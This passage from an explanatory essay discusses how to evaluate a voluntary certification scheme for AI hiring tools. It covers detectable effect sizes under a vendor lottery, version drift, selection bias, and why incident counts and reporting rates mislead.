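Measuring every tool before the lottery would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 5.2 points, if vendors' earlier and later miss rates have a correlation of 0.7. The study could then detect a fall from 25% to 20%, but would probably miss a fall to 23%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 6.7 points. For a first study of a voluntary scheme, reporting the whole interval seems more useful than arguing about the cut-off.

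The guidelines are for trials in which only some people get access to an AI system, but two of their warnings apply here. The first is that models may change during the study. The guidelines recommend keeping the same version throughout, but that would defeat the purpose here because vendors are supposed to improve their tools in order to pass. Researchers should record every version instead. The second warning is that the comparison group may get some of the treatment anyway. Vendors in the queue can read the published criteria and start improving their tools, so the study may underestimate the scheme's effect.

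A lottery among vendors that apply for certification also leaves out those that never apply, and employers need to know about them too. Researchers could study these vendors through employers, who have the job applications and can arrange work samples without the vendor's cooperation. Comparing the two groups' miss rates from before the scheme opened would show whether better or worse vendors tended to apply.

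### Why counting incidents is not enough

Counting complaints and incident reports would be a cheaper way to compare certified and uncertified tools, but the counts have to be divided by how much the tools are used. Suppose certified tools produce 40 reports in a year while handling 20 million applications, and uncertified tools produce 25 while handling 5 million. The certified tools have more reports but a lower rate, at 2 per million applications compared with 5. Vendors can easily provide these usage figures but may prefer to keep them private.

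Rates can mislead as well, because certification changes the share of incidents that people report. A certified vendor may have to run a complaints channel and report what it learns. Suppose it reports 80% of its incidents, while an uncertified vendor reports 20%. If their reported rates are 2 and 1 per million, their true rates are 2.5 and 5. Certification would appear to have doubled the incident rate when it had halved it. Incident reports are useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but to compare the two groups, researchers should use cases drawn at random from both.

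In the EU, some of this data will be hard to recover once the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools apply in December 2027. Researchers could still compare tools that have a voluntary certificate with tools that have only the vendor's own declaration. But to find out whether the declaration helps, they would need miss rates from before the deadline, so someone would have to start collecting work samples in 2027.
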